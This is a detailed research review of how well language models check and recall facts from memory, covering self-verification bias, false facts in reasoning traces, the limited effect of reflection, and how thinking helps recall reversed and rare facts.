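GPT 5.4 did well when two friends offered it two basketball scores, but the same ability would be much less useful in a search. Suppose it listed 20 plausible scores for a game, including the right one, and checked each. It would accept the right score 80% of the time and each wrong score 12% of the time, so it would accept an average of 2.28 of the 19 wrong scores. Only 26% of the scores it accepted would be right, compared with 50% when it answered the question directly. With seven or more wrong scores on the list, most of the scores it accepted would be wrong.

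Even this is probably too optimistic. A model needs a search only for the games whose scores it can't produce, and those are likely to be the games on which it verifies scores least accurately. If all of GPT 5.4's verification errors fell on the half of the games it couldn't answer, it would accept only 60% of the true scores for those games and reject only 76% of the false ones. Only 12% of the scores it accepted from a list of 20 would then be right.

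This resolves much of the apparent contradiction. A model can score well on the usual measure of recognition and still fail at generate-and-verify, so Gemini could produce Chaudhry and colleagues' result even if it judges individual names well.

### The model's own mistakes

Models also struggle to check a single answer of their own, which the number of candidates can't explain. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge each answer with a single letter. The model got 75.5% of the questions right. It confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

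Gemma's checks missed two in every three mistakes, but if it had withheld the answers it rejected, about 82% of the rest would have been right. When the researchers asked it for a second answer after the check, its accuracy rose to 79.2%. So checking a fact against memory can help a little, even though Song and colleagues found no benefit from filtering.

Kumaran and colleagues then replaced Gemma's answers to 1,929 of the questions with wrong answers from GPT-4o. The prompt called every answer "the candidate's", including Gemma's own, so it didn't reveal which model had written each one.

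| Wrong answer | How often Gemma accepted it |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% |
| Plausible, from GPT-4o | 31% |
| Related to the topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| From an unrelated subject | 2% |

Gemma was therefore nearly twice as likely to accept its own mistakes as it was to accept plausible wrong answers from GPT-4o. But the comparison isn't quite fair. Gemma's mistakes all come from questions it couldn't answer, whereas GPT-4o's wrong answers cover every question, including the many that Gemma could answer. Rejecting a wrong capital of Australia is much easier if you know the right one. A fairer test would use only the questions that Gemma got wrong.

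In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of these influences in a larger comparison. They had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had written each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each model was as a judge and how convincing each model's mistakes were in general, they found that all six still favoured their own mistakes. The odds of a model accepting its own mistakes were between 2.32 and 8.53 times the odds of it accepting another model's. A model that accepted half of the other models' mistakes would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

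These adjustments matter because some models make more convincing mistakes. In *Hard2Verify*, a 2025 test of mathematical proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at spotting errors in its own work than in other models' work. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's work, so the errors may have been hard for any model to find.

Even Jin and colleagues' result could partly reflect ignorance, since a model's own mistakes always fall on questions that it got wrong. Whether a model prefers its own answers or doesn't know better, self-checking requires it to judge the mistakes that it is worst at rejecting. Starting again doesn't reliably help either. When Jin and colleagues had models answer again without seeing the wrong answer, the models gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. These questions depended on images as well as stored facts, so the exact rates may not carry over to questions about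 stored facts alone.

Good average scores can hide this weakness. *LUMOS* tested OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data, on multiple-choice questions about material that was either in the training data or too recent to be. On academic material it had trained on, the largest model judged its own answers with about 84% accuracy, but approving every answer would have scored about 83%. On recent events, it answered about 44% of the questions correctly and judged its answers with 53–55% accuracy, while rejecting every answer would have scored about 56%.

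Other models do benefit from judging their own answers, but not consistently. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared these judgements with a simpler signal, the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its answer. The judgements were clearly better than this signal for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions. For a similarly sized model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, they were weak or harmful on the same questions and worse than the simpler signal on a test of common misconceptions.

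The celebrity search is unusual because Gemini had no evidence favouring most of its candidates, which made them more like wrong answers from a user. With an ordinary factual question, a model usually starts with the answer it rates most likely. If that answer is wrong, it is also one of the hardest for the model to recognise as wrong.

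## Do models catch false facts in their own reasoning?

Models catch some of the false facts in their own reasoning, but nobody has measured how many. The evidence so far is indirect. Traces that contain a false fact end in a correct answer less often than traces without one, and models usually keep an answer after reviewing it.

The false fact may be in an intermediate step rather than the answer. To identify the tenth king of Nepal, a model might start by listing the first nine, and a mistake anywhere in the list could lead it to the wrong king.

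### Why thinking helps with simple questions

A question such as "Who wrote this novel?" leaves nothing to work out, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in three models that can answer with or without thinking (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B). They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a dataset that covers facts such as a book's author or a person's spouse.

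Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and sometimes nearly doubled it. To summarise the improvement, the researchers used a weighted average,

Ω = Σ k × (onₖ − offₖ) / offₖ ÷ Σ k,

where onₖ and offₖ are pass@k with and without thinking, and k runs from 1 to 100. Large values of k count for more, so Ω mainly reflects whether a model can produce the answer at all, not whether it does so on the first try. By this measure, questions that needed several steps gained no more than simple ones, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison. Thinking therefore seems to have helped mostly with retrieving the fact.

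Part of the benefit of thinking doesn't depend on the words in the trace. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length, and had the model answer. First-try accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain didn't come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. Longer filler probably helps because each extra token gives the network another pass through its layers before it answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

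With its real traces, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the first try. Meaningless filler thus accounted for most of the first-try improvement, so a model can answer better after thinking without checking anything. The comparison is slightly rough because the figures for real traces leave out 25 and 39 questions.

Filler of any length still did worse than real traces over many tries. The rest of the traces' benefit came from the facts in them. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the facts from each trace, then removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either in the prompt with thinking switched off or in place of its trace. Both methods clearly beat filler of a similar length. On EntityQuestions, a short list of facts in place of the trace worked as well as the full trace.

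In one example, researchers asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it gave a wrong name. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly without thinking when the prompt contained the list, even though the researchers had removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth. When filler of the same length replaced the list, the model named the seventh king.

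Recalling related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve, an effect called factual priming. The benefit shrank but didn't disappear when facts containing any mention of the answer were removed. However, the model writes these facts from memory, so some of them will be false.

### False facts and wrong answers

False facts are fairly common in traces. Jiao, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Trustworthy Reasoning*, scored the factual accuracy of reasoning at about 82% for both Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1. They used a classifier they had trained on passages with randomly swapped names, such as one in which the actor Gene Wilder was born in 1825. A model's own mistakes are usually more plausible than that, so the classifier may have missed some.

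Gekhman and colleagues took 100 traces for each question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each extracted fact separately with a web search. A trace counted as clean if all its facts were correct and as hallucinated if at least one was wrong. They left out traces with no facts and traces with facts that the search couldn't settle.

On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces without a false fact led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of the traces with one. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. The researchers had already removed statements that linked the model's answer to the question, so these gaps do not come from counting wrong final answers as hallucinations.

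The labels have some weaknesses. The researchers checked 20 of them by hand and found all 20 correct, but a checker that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time. The researchers also instructed the checker to label a fact incorrect if it found no evidence for it. Some true but obscure facts may therefore have counted as false, and models also tend to get obscure questions wrong.

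More importantly, the audit didn't record what the model did after writing a false fact. It might have corrected the fact two lines later, ignored it, or built its answer on it. The 26.4% of hallucinated traces that still reached a correct answer could include all three, since a false statement about an author's birthplace may not affect the answer to a question about a book. The audit measures how often false facts and wrong answers occur together, so any claim about whether the model noticed a false fact is an inference from that.

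### Comparing traces for the same question

Pooling all the questions could create a gap even if false facts did no harm, because a hard question makes both false facts and wrong answers more likely. Here is an invented example with two questions and 100 traces for each:

| | Clean traces | Correct answers | Traces with a false fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
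| Hard question | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Both together | 100 | 74 (74%) | 100 | 26 (26%) |

A false fact makes no difference to either question, yet the pooled figures differ by 48 percentage points.

Gekhman and colleagues compared clean reasoning traces with hallucinated ones, which contained false facts, within each question. They kept questions with at least ten traces of each kind and dropped those that the model always or never got right. For each remaining question, they plotted the accuracy of the hallucinated traces against the accuracy of the clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points should scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

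If the first line starts at zero, a model that is right in 50% of its clean traces for a question would be right in about 42% of its other traces for that question. This difference is real but much smaller than the one in the pooled traces.

Some of the gap could be noise. An accuracy based on ten traces is a rough estimate, and errors in the horizontal measurement flatten an ordinary fitted line even when there is no effect. If the true accuracies average 50% across questions, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the expected slope would be about 0.85 with ten clean traces per question and about 0.96 with 40, even if false facts were harmless. Each question had up to 100 traces split between the two groups, so most questions probably had well over ten clean ones, and noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The average difference between the groups would have been easier to interpret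 than a slope, but the researchers don't report it.

The comparison also doesn't establish what causes the gap. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, that the false facts were observed rather than inserted, so difficulty, confidence or some other property of the traces might explain the gap. Comparing traces for the same question controls for most of the differences in difficulty, but two attempts at one question can still differ in other ways.

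One such difference is the number of facts. If each fact has a 90% chance of being right, a trace with five facts has a 41% chance of containing a false one, and a trace with 20 facts has an 88% chance. A model may well write more facts when it has trouble finding the answer. Longer traces would then contain more false facts and end in wrong answers more often, even if the false facts didn't cause the wrong answers.

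Researchers could settle whether models catch false facts in their own reasoning by changing one fact in a clean trace, having the model answer again, and measuring how often the answer changes. They could also correct the false fact in a hallucinated trace. Gekhman and colleagues have already replaced whole traces with filler and lists, so both experiments would need only a small change to their method.

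### Keeping only the clean traces

The researchers also estimated how much accuracy would improve if Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only from its better traces. For each question, they calculated the chance of drawing a correct answer from all the model's traces, from only those containing facts, and from only those whose facts the web search had confirmed.

| Traces used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
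|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those with facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only those with facts that were all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Choosing traces that contained correct facts produced a gain of 3.4 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 2.9 on EntityQuestions. On SimpleQA-Verified, about two-thirds of the gain came from choosing traces that contained any facts, true or false. Requiring the facts to be correct added only 1.1 points there and 1.4 on EntityQuestions.

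These small gains provide another estimate of the effect within questions. If half of a typical question's factual traces had a false or unconfirmed fact, the gap between those traces and the clean ones would be only two to three points, compared with 15 and 39 points in the pooled traces. Unlike the graphs, this estimate includes questions that the model always or never got right. Most of the pooled gap therefore probably comes from differences in difficulty between questions.

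In this simulation, web search rather than the model identified the traces without false facts. The result gives an idea of how much accurate checks could help, not how much Gemini could gain by checking itself. Anyone who can look up every fact in 100 traces could also look up the answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct intermediate facts during training might bring some of the benefit without a search.

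### How often a second look changes the answer

Another way to study self-checks is to look at what a model does when it keeps thinking after reaching an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, did this for eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, ranging from fairly routine to olympiad level. They collected 3,427 traces from each model and used another model to mark every line that contained a possible answer. They counted the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

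Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they presumably had more to correct.

The 2% figure is less bad than it sounds, because a model that usually gets the right answer first has little to correct, and a good check should confirm a right answer. How often a model corrects a wrong answer is a more useful measure. Kang and colleagues report this for two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, after training them to imitate reasoning traces. When one answer was wrong, the next was right only about 4% to 6% of the time.

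However, a model can reflect several times, and the corrections add up. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Its later thinking therefore removed about a fifth of its mistakes, or somewhat less if the program that detected answers sometimes stopped it too early.

Other studies of reasoning models also found many checks that changed nothing. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Liu, Shen and colleagues blocked the word "wait" whenever a model gave it a low probability. This made five models write 8.4% to 18.7% less, with almost no loss of accuracy. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the model QwQ often checked its work again after answering. These checks corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

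Kang and colleagues' results are about mathematics, not recalled facts, so they don't show whether corrections are even rarer when a model has to check from memory. Kumaran and colleagues' trivia test gives some reason to doubt that they are, because Gemma's accuracy rose by 3.7 points when it checked its answers and then answered again, slightly more than the largest gain in the mathematics study.

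### Noticing a bad thought and recovering from it

A model might fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't detect it, or because it detects it but continues the same line of reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detection and recovery separately. They gave questions in mathematics, science and programming to five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces.

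In one test, the researchers showed a model a question and someone else's reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning was useful. In the other, they placed the same reasoning at the start of the model's own trace and let the model continue from there.

| Type of reasoning | When asked to judge it | When it began the model's own trace |
|---|---|---|
| Rambling with no information | Easiest to spot | Accuracy fell |
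| About an unrelated question | Nearly perfect in large models | Accuracy fell severely |
| About a slightly different question | Harder to spot | Accuracy fell severely if the passage was complete |
| A wrong solution to the right question | Very hard to spot | Accuracy fell severely |

In the worst case, the model lost 92% of its original accuracy. The gap between identifying unhelpful text and recovering from it is clearest when the text addresses an unrelated question. A large model could almost always identify a passage about photosynthesis as unhelpful for a polynomial problem, but if its own trace began with that passage, it often continued reasoning about photosynthesis.

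The researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after short unrelated passages. In 29 of them, the model reconsidered at least once, but only a detail of the wrong problem. In 16 of 30 successes, it detected that it had been working on the wrong question.

Telling the model in the prompt to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted passage worked better, particularly for wrong solutions and complete passages about a slightly different question. Models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy on these two types of passage. *FoE* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with later solutions in long traces. When researchers inserted a hint that there was an error, models made a fake correction 64.2% of the time and refused to correct anything 31.1% of the time.

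False facts are probably more like the wrong solutions than the passage about photosynthesis, because they too are on topic and look normal. Models were poor even at noticing the wrong solutions. However, Yang and colleagues didn't insert individual false facts into otherwise sound reasoning, and a single false sentence might be easier to abandon than a whole line of thought.

### Making the same mistake again

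*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) examined what models do after someone tells them that an attempt failed. Eight models had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test without copying existing ones. The test consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but people tend to say 10 cents.

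Three other models judged the results. For each question that failed, the model that wrote it explained what was wrong, wrote itself advice, and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85.4% failed in the same way as the first attempt.

Much of that repetition would have happened by chance, because some faults are far more common than others. If the faults in the second attempts had been drawn at random from the same mix, 74.7% would have matched. The models repeated faults about 11 percentage points more often than that. A plain retry also worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, so much of the improvement may have come from trying again.

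One of the failures did involve a false fact. OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads spreading across a lake and wrote that it wasn't part of the test, though it is one of the test's standard questions. After its first attempt failed, the model submitted the riddle again with the same justification. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the test's original questions when asked. o4-mini may therefore have had the right fact in its weights without using it.

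The models were writing puzzles rather than recalling facts, and they reflected on their failures only after judges had found them. The repetition figure therefore measures how well models repair faults once they have been told that an attempt failed. The judges also agreed only moderately with people who reviewed a sample.

### Why a check can repeat the error

Checking a claim from memory is useful only if the check can be right when the claim is wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 20 of them false. If checking against an independent source catches 80% of the false claims, four remain undetected.

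Now suppose the model checks the facts itself. Ten of the false ones are slips, which it would usually get right on another try, and the other ten match false associations in its weights. If the model catches 80% of the slips and none of the others, 12 false facts remain. Repeated checks could catch the last two slips but not the other ten, because each check retrieves the same false associations.

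Nobody has measured what share of the false facts in reasoning traces belongs to each of these two kinds. The models in Jin and colleagues' study usually gave much the same wrong answer when they started again, which suggests that lasting errors are common, at least for questions about medical images.

A mistake in the context can bias a model's later check even if its weights contain the right fact. Suppose a model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When it checks, "Sydney" is already in its context, which may prompt it to recall that Sydney is the country's largest city and has a famous opera house. Both facts are true and fit the claim, but neither is evidence for it. A question that doesn't mention Sydney, such as which city contains the national parliament, would be a better check.

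The experiments with lists of facts suggest that recalling true facts can steer a model towards the right answer, so recalling false ones could presumably mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues didn't insert false facts to test this.

Later reasoning steps can be consistent with a false premise. Jiao and colleagues imagine a model that wrongly assumes morphine is suitable for a vomiting one-year-old, then carefully calculates a dose from the child's weight. Rechecking the multiplication, however many times, would not reveal that the child shouldn't have the drug. Independent evidence can stop such an error from spreading, as Yu and colleagues note, but a self-check may repeat the false premise.

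Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate mistakes that a model can't recognise from those it could recognise but leaves alone. The experiment put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The measure, called the blind spot, is

1 − (accuracy after its own mistake ÷ accuracy after the user's mistake).

Models without reasoning training often fail to correct mistakes in their own answers that they would correct in a user's message. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 such models, which means that a model that corrected 60% of the mistakes in a user's message would correct only about 21% of the same mistakes in its own answer. The models evidently had the knowledge needed to correct them, and adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

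But these were planted mistakes, mostly in arithmetic and mathematics. Tsui also collected models' own mistakes, including factual ones, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to catch at least that share, and might catch some of the others with a better prompt. For many of them, though, the models may have lacked the right fact, which adding "wait" can't supply.

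### When reflection does help

Some checks work. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a small Qwen model received arithmetic and equations with one planted error and often identified the step where the error began. As in the CountDown puzzles, the text contained all the evidence the model needed. A model can check facts the same way if it has written down two that conflict, although Gemini missed two such contradictions in the search for the free-diver.

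Better prompts may also help. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* looked at 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, and found that explicitly prompting for richer reflection could improve the result. The easiest factual errors to fix this way should be those where the model has stored the right fact but failed to retrieve it, since it only has to retrieve the fact on another attempt.

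Reflective text can improve a model's answers even if it seldom corrects anything. Kang and colleagues trained two models on mathematics traces cut off after one to six answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the traces with the most reflection gave final accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on those with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for 0.3. The researchers suggest that the longer traces showed the models more ways to solve each problem.

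Varying how many of the training traces contained a successful correction, from none to all of them, had no clear effect on accuracy and didn't make the models any better at correcting their own wrong answers.

Something similar may have happened in Chaudhry and colleagues' study, where the teacher wrote deliberate mistakes followed by corrections. Those passages could have helped Gemini search its memory more widely without teaching it to recognise a false fact. This is only a guess, because Kang and colleagues' models learned mathematics by imitation, while Gemini also went through reinforcement learning on facts.

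## How far does thinking help models recall real facts?

Thinking helps models recall many real facts that they have stored but can't produce directly. On facts from Wikipedia, it brought GPT-5's recall on reversed questions within about two percentage points of its recall on direct ones. But Gemini still did poorly on invented celebrities, even after special training. Thinking helps much less when a model has no way to reach the fact.

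The Wikipedia result comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, in which Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models. The title contrasts facts that are missing from the weights (empty shelves) with stored facts that a model can't retrieve (lost keys).

### Encoded facts and known facts

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts with ten questions each. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the facts from Wikipedia pages and wrote the questions, and a filter based on web search removed questions with more than one good answer.

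Each fact links two things in the order in which the Wikipedia text mentions them. In one article, the Scottish band Love and Money comes first and its bassist, Bobby Paterson, comes later. The ten questions about this fact are:

| Questions | What the model receives | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The article's text up to Paterson's name, either to complete or with a question at the end | Whether the model has encoded the fact |
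| 2 | A direct question, in two wordings, with Paterson as the answer | Recall |
| 2 | A reversed question, in two wordings, with Love and Money as the answer | Recall |
| 4 | The direct and reversed questions again, with four options each | Recognition |

Each model answered every question eight times. Its grade on a question is

g = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Vague or partly correct answers don't count.

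A model has encoded a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the first two questions, which it always answers without thinking. It knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. Completing the text once suggests that a fact is stored, but a model that knows the fact should also answer correctly when the question is reworded or reversed. So a model that always names Paterson but can't name his band doesn't know the fact.

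### Stored but out of reach

The strongest models had encoded nearly everything but still failed to recall a lot of it.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | Encoded, but not known even with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
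| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1% | 45.1% | 19.2% | 26.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

The last two columns together cover the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. For Gemini 3 Pro, these were about 26% of all facts, and thinking recovered 58% of them. For GPT-5, they were about 34%, and thinking recovered 64%. Across models trained to think, thinking recovered roughly 40% to 65% of these facts, compared with less than 20% of facts that a model hadn't encoded.

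Gemma 3 27B recovered only about 21%. It had no special training in thinking and wrote out its reasoning only because it was prompted to. This prompting made some Gemma models more likely to give at least one right answer in eight tries, but less likely to be right in nearly all of them. Models may therefore need training in thinking for it to improve their recall, although the Gemma models also differ from the others in size and data.

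The figures for encoding are probably too high, because the text before the missing name, typically about 100 words, may sometimes narrow the answer enough for a model to guess it. The researchers tried to exclude such cases, but they relied on a language model to find them, which may have missed some.

Both encoding questions also ask for whatever comes second in the text. They can show that a model has stored the link from Love and Money to Paterson, but they don't test the reverse link. If a fact and its reverse are stored separately in the weights, as Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments suggest, some of these "lost keys" could be links the model never stored.

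The recovery rates also include some luck. Suppose a model always answers three of the four recall questions correctly and has a 50% chance of answering the other correctly on each try. It will get that question right in at least five of eight tries only 36% of the time, so it will usually be counted as not knowing the fact. But if the researchers repeated the test with the model's thinking still off, 36% of those failures would become successes.

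Luck can't explain all of the improvement, because models trained to think also answered more questions correctly in nearly all of their eight tries. Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly makes stored facts easier to retrieve, much as listing the kings of Nepal helped Gemini name the tenth. They consider it less likely that models work out the answer from other facts, because the questions need only one fact and thinking rarely helped with facts the model hadn't encoded. They concede that the second reason is weak, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the facts needed to infer it.

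### Rare facts and reversed questions

Thinking added the most percentage points where recall was worst. The researchers compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages with those from the most-viewed fifth, and direct questions with reversed ones. The figures below cover only encoded facts, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model and type of question | Recalled without thinking | Added by thinking | Share of failures that thinking recovered |
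|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 84.6% | 11.3 points | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts | 63.3% | 20.1 points | 55% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | 12 points | 70% |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | 74% | 19 points | 73% |

The gain on rare facts looks less impressive as a share of initial failures, shown in the last column. Gemini 3 Pro had more than twice as many rare facts as common ones left to recover, and it recovered a smaller share of them. GPT-5 recovered about the same share of its failures on direct and reversed questions, so it gained more points on reversed questions mainly because it had failed more of them.

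Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of rare facts in its weights, compared with 99.5% of popular ones, a much smaller gap than the one in recall. When larger models didn't know a fact, the most common reason was that the question was reversed. In 40% to 50% of the cases where they didn't know a fact, they failed only in the reversed direction, and in another 15% to 30% they failed in both directions.

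Reversing the questions did not hurt performance when they were multiple choice, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed version. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it.

A model that can recall a fact in only one direction could produce the same result. The options for the reversed question about Paterson are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Once the model has read "Love and Money", it can go from band to bassist, the order it learned, and match the name to Paterson. Gemini checked Dominic Mullins the same way, but it had to come up with his name first.

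The near-zero celebrity score in Lampinen and colleagues' 2025 tests fits this interpretation. Those tests also offered four names, but the fine-tuned model's prompt didn't include them, so the model couldn't read a name and then recall the description.

### Why real reversals may be easier

Both the celebrity and the Wikipedia experiments included Gemini 2.5 Flash. After ordinary fine-tuning, it couldn't answer Chaudhry and colleagues' reversed questions about celebrities at all. On WikiProfile, it was the only one of the 13 models that did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. The difference in results therefore can't come from a difference in the underlying model. It more likely comes from the facts themselves and how the model learned them.

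One possible explanation is that real facts appear in both orders in the pretraining data. Berglund and colleagues suspected in 2023 that useful information usually appears there several times in different orders, which could hide the reversal curse. WikiProfile takes its direct order from a single Wikipedia text, but another page might mention Paterson first and his band second. The "reversed" question would then follow an order the model has already seen.

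Real facts also connect to other facts. Several films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a question asking for one of them could have more than one right answer. The researchers' example of a usable question therefore adds that Paola Cortellesi directed the film. A model can recall Cortellesi's films and check which one premiered at the festival (*There's Still Tomorrow*). The added detail makes this a non-strict reversal. The reversed question about Love and Money also mentions Friends Again, the former band of three of its founders, which gives the model another place to start. By contrast, nothing else in the training text connected the invented free-diver's description to his name.

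This explanation is plausible but untested. Models learn real facts during pretraining, from far more varied text than researchers use for fine-tuning, and this might make their memory more flexible even when a fact is always stated in the same order. The names of real people and films may also be easier to guess than those of invented celebrities.

In Chaudhry and colleagues' taxonomies, thinking helped much more with non-strict reversals than with strict ones in the same set of invented facts. This is some evidence that connections matter, but it doesn't show how often real facts have such connections.

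A direct test would need a model with public training data. Berglund and colleagues proposed searching such data for facts that appear in only one order. Researchers could sort real facts into three groups: those stated in both orders, those stated in one order but connected to the answer by other facts, and those stated in one order with no such connection. If the explanation is right, thinking should help least with the last group, even when facts in all three groups are equally common.

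Frequency needs controlling because it can create its own imbalance. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) used pretraining data to estimate how often entities occur. Models recognised a fact and its reverse unequally when one entity was much more frequent than the other. WikiProfile's multiple-choice averages could hide these differences.

### Practice on trivia

Ma and Hewitt studied whether models could learn to reason better about facts. Before any extra training, GPT-OSS-20B scored 45.2% on trivia when made to answer without reasoning and 60.1% when it reasoned as usual. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised this to 61.2%. The instruction slightly lowered the maths scores of all three open models they tested. Ma and Hewitt infer that these models had already learned to reason well about mathematics, but not about their own stored knowledge.

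They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the answer and its format, and tested it on five question sets.

| Test | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.1% | 70.0% | 9.9 points |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 30.7% | 34.9% | 4.2 points |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 25.5% | 27.6% | 2.1 points |
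| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 3.5% | 4.1% | 0.6 points |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions needing several steps) | 71.5% | 74.5% | 3.0 points |

For the first four tests, another model extracted the single answer from each response, and that answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. When an exact match was required, the trivia gain was 27.1 points. Much of that gain probably came from learning to answer in a short phrase, since the reward gave full credit only for exact matches, so the table's scores are a better measure of recall.

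Relative to the starting scores, the gain on SimpleQA is about as large as the trivia gain, but it wasn't statistically significant. Yang and colleagues also saw no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA.

Some of the trivia gain may come from facts the model learned from the training questions. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Ma and Hewitt don't report removing test questions that overlapped with the training questions. This matters less for the other four tests, which come from different datasets.

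The reasoning in the traces did not look better after training. In one example, the question was who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*. The untrained model suggested Rabindranath Tagore, switched to "Abdul Hamid", wrote "Let's check", then repeated the second name and confirmed it without recalling any evidence. The trained model simply wrote the correct answer, Rudyard Kipling.

Another question was which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam as its largest hydroelectric plant. The trained model suggested Mexico and recalled the dam's fuller name and the Grijalva River, but then considered Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before returning to Mexico, the correct answer. Guessing is much more practical here than in the celebrity search because there are only about 200 countries and the dam's Spanish name makes some of them more likely.

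On trivia, the trained model's traces averaged 55 tokens when it was right and 227 when it was wrong. A long trace usually meant that the model had trouble recalling the fact.

### Thinking for longer

Turning thinking on and making a model think for longer have quite different effects. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models without access to search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure. Turning on a modest amount of thinking had these effects on SimpleQA:

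| Model | Right, without thinking | Right, with thinking | Wrong, without thinking | Wrong, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |

(The models declined to answer the remaining questions.)

GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini also got more right, but it attempted many more questions and got most of the additional ones wrong. Qwen3-8B mainly declined to answer more often, which made it more reliable without improving its recall.

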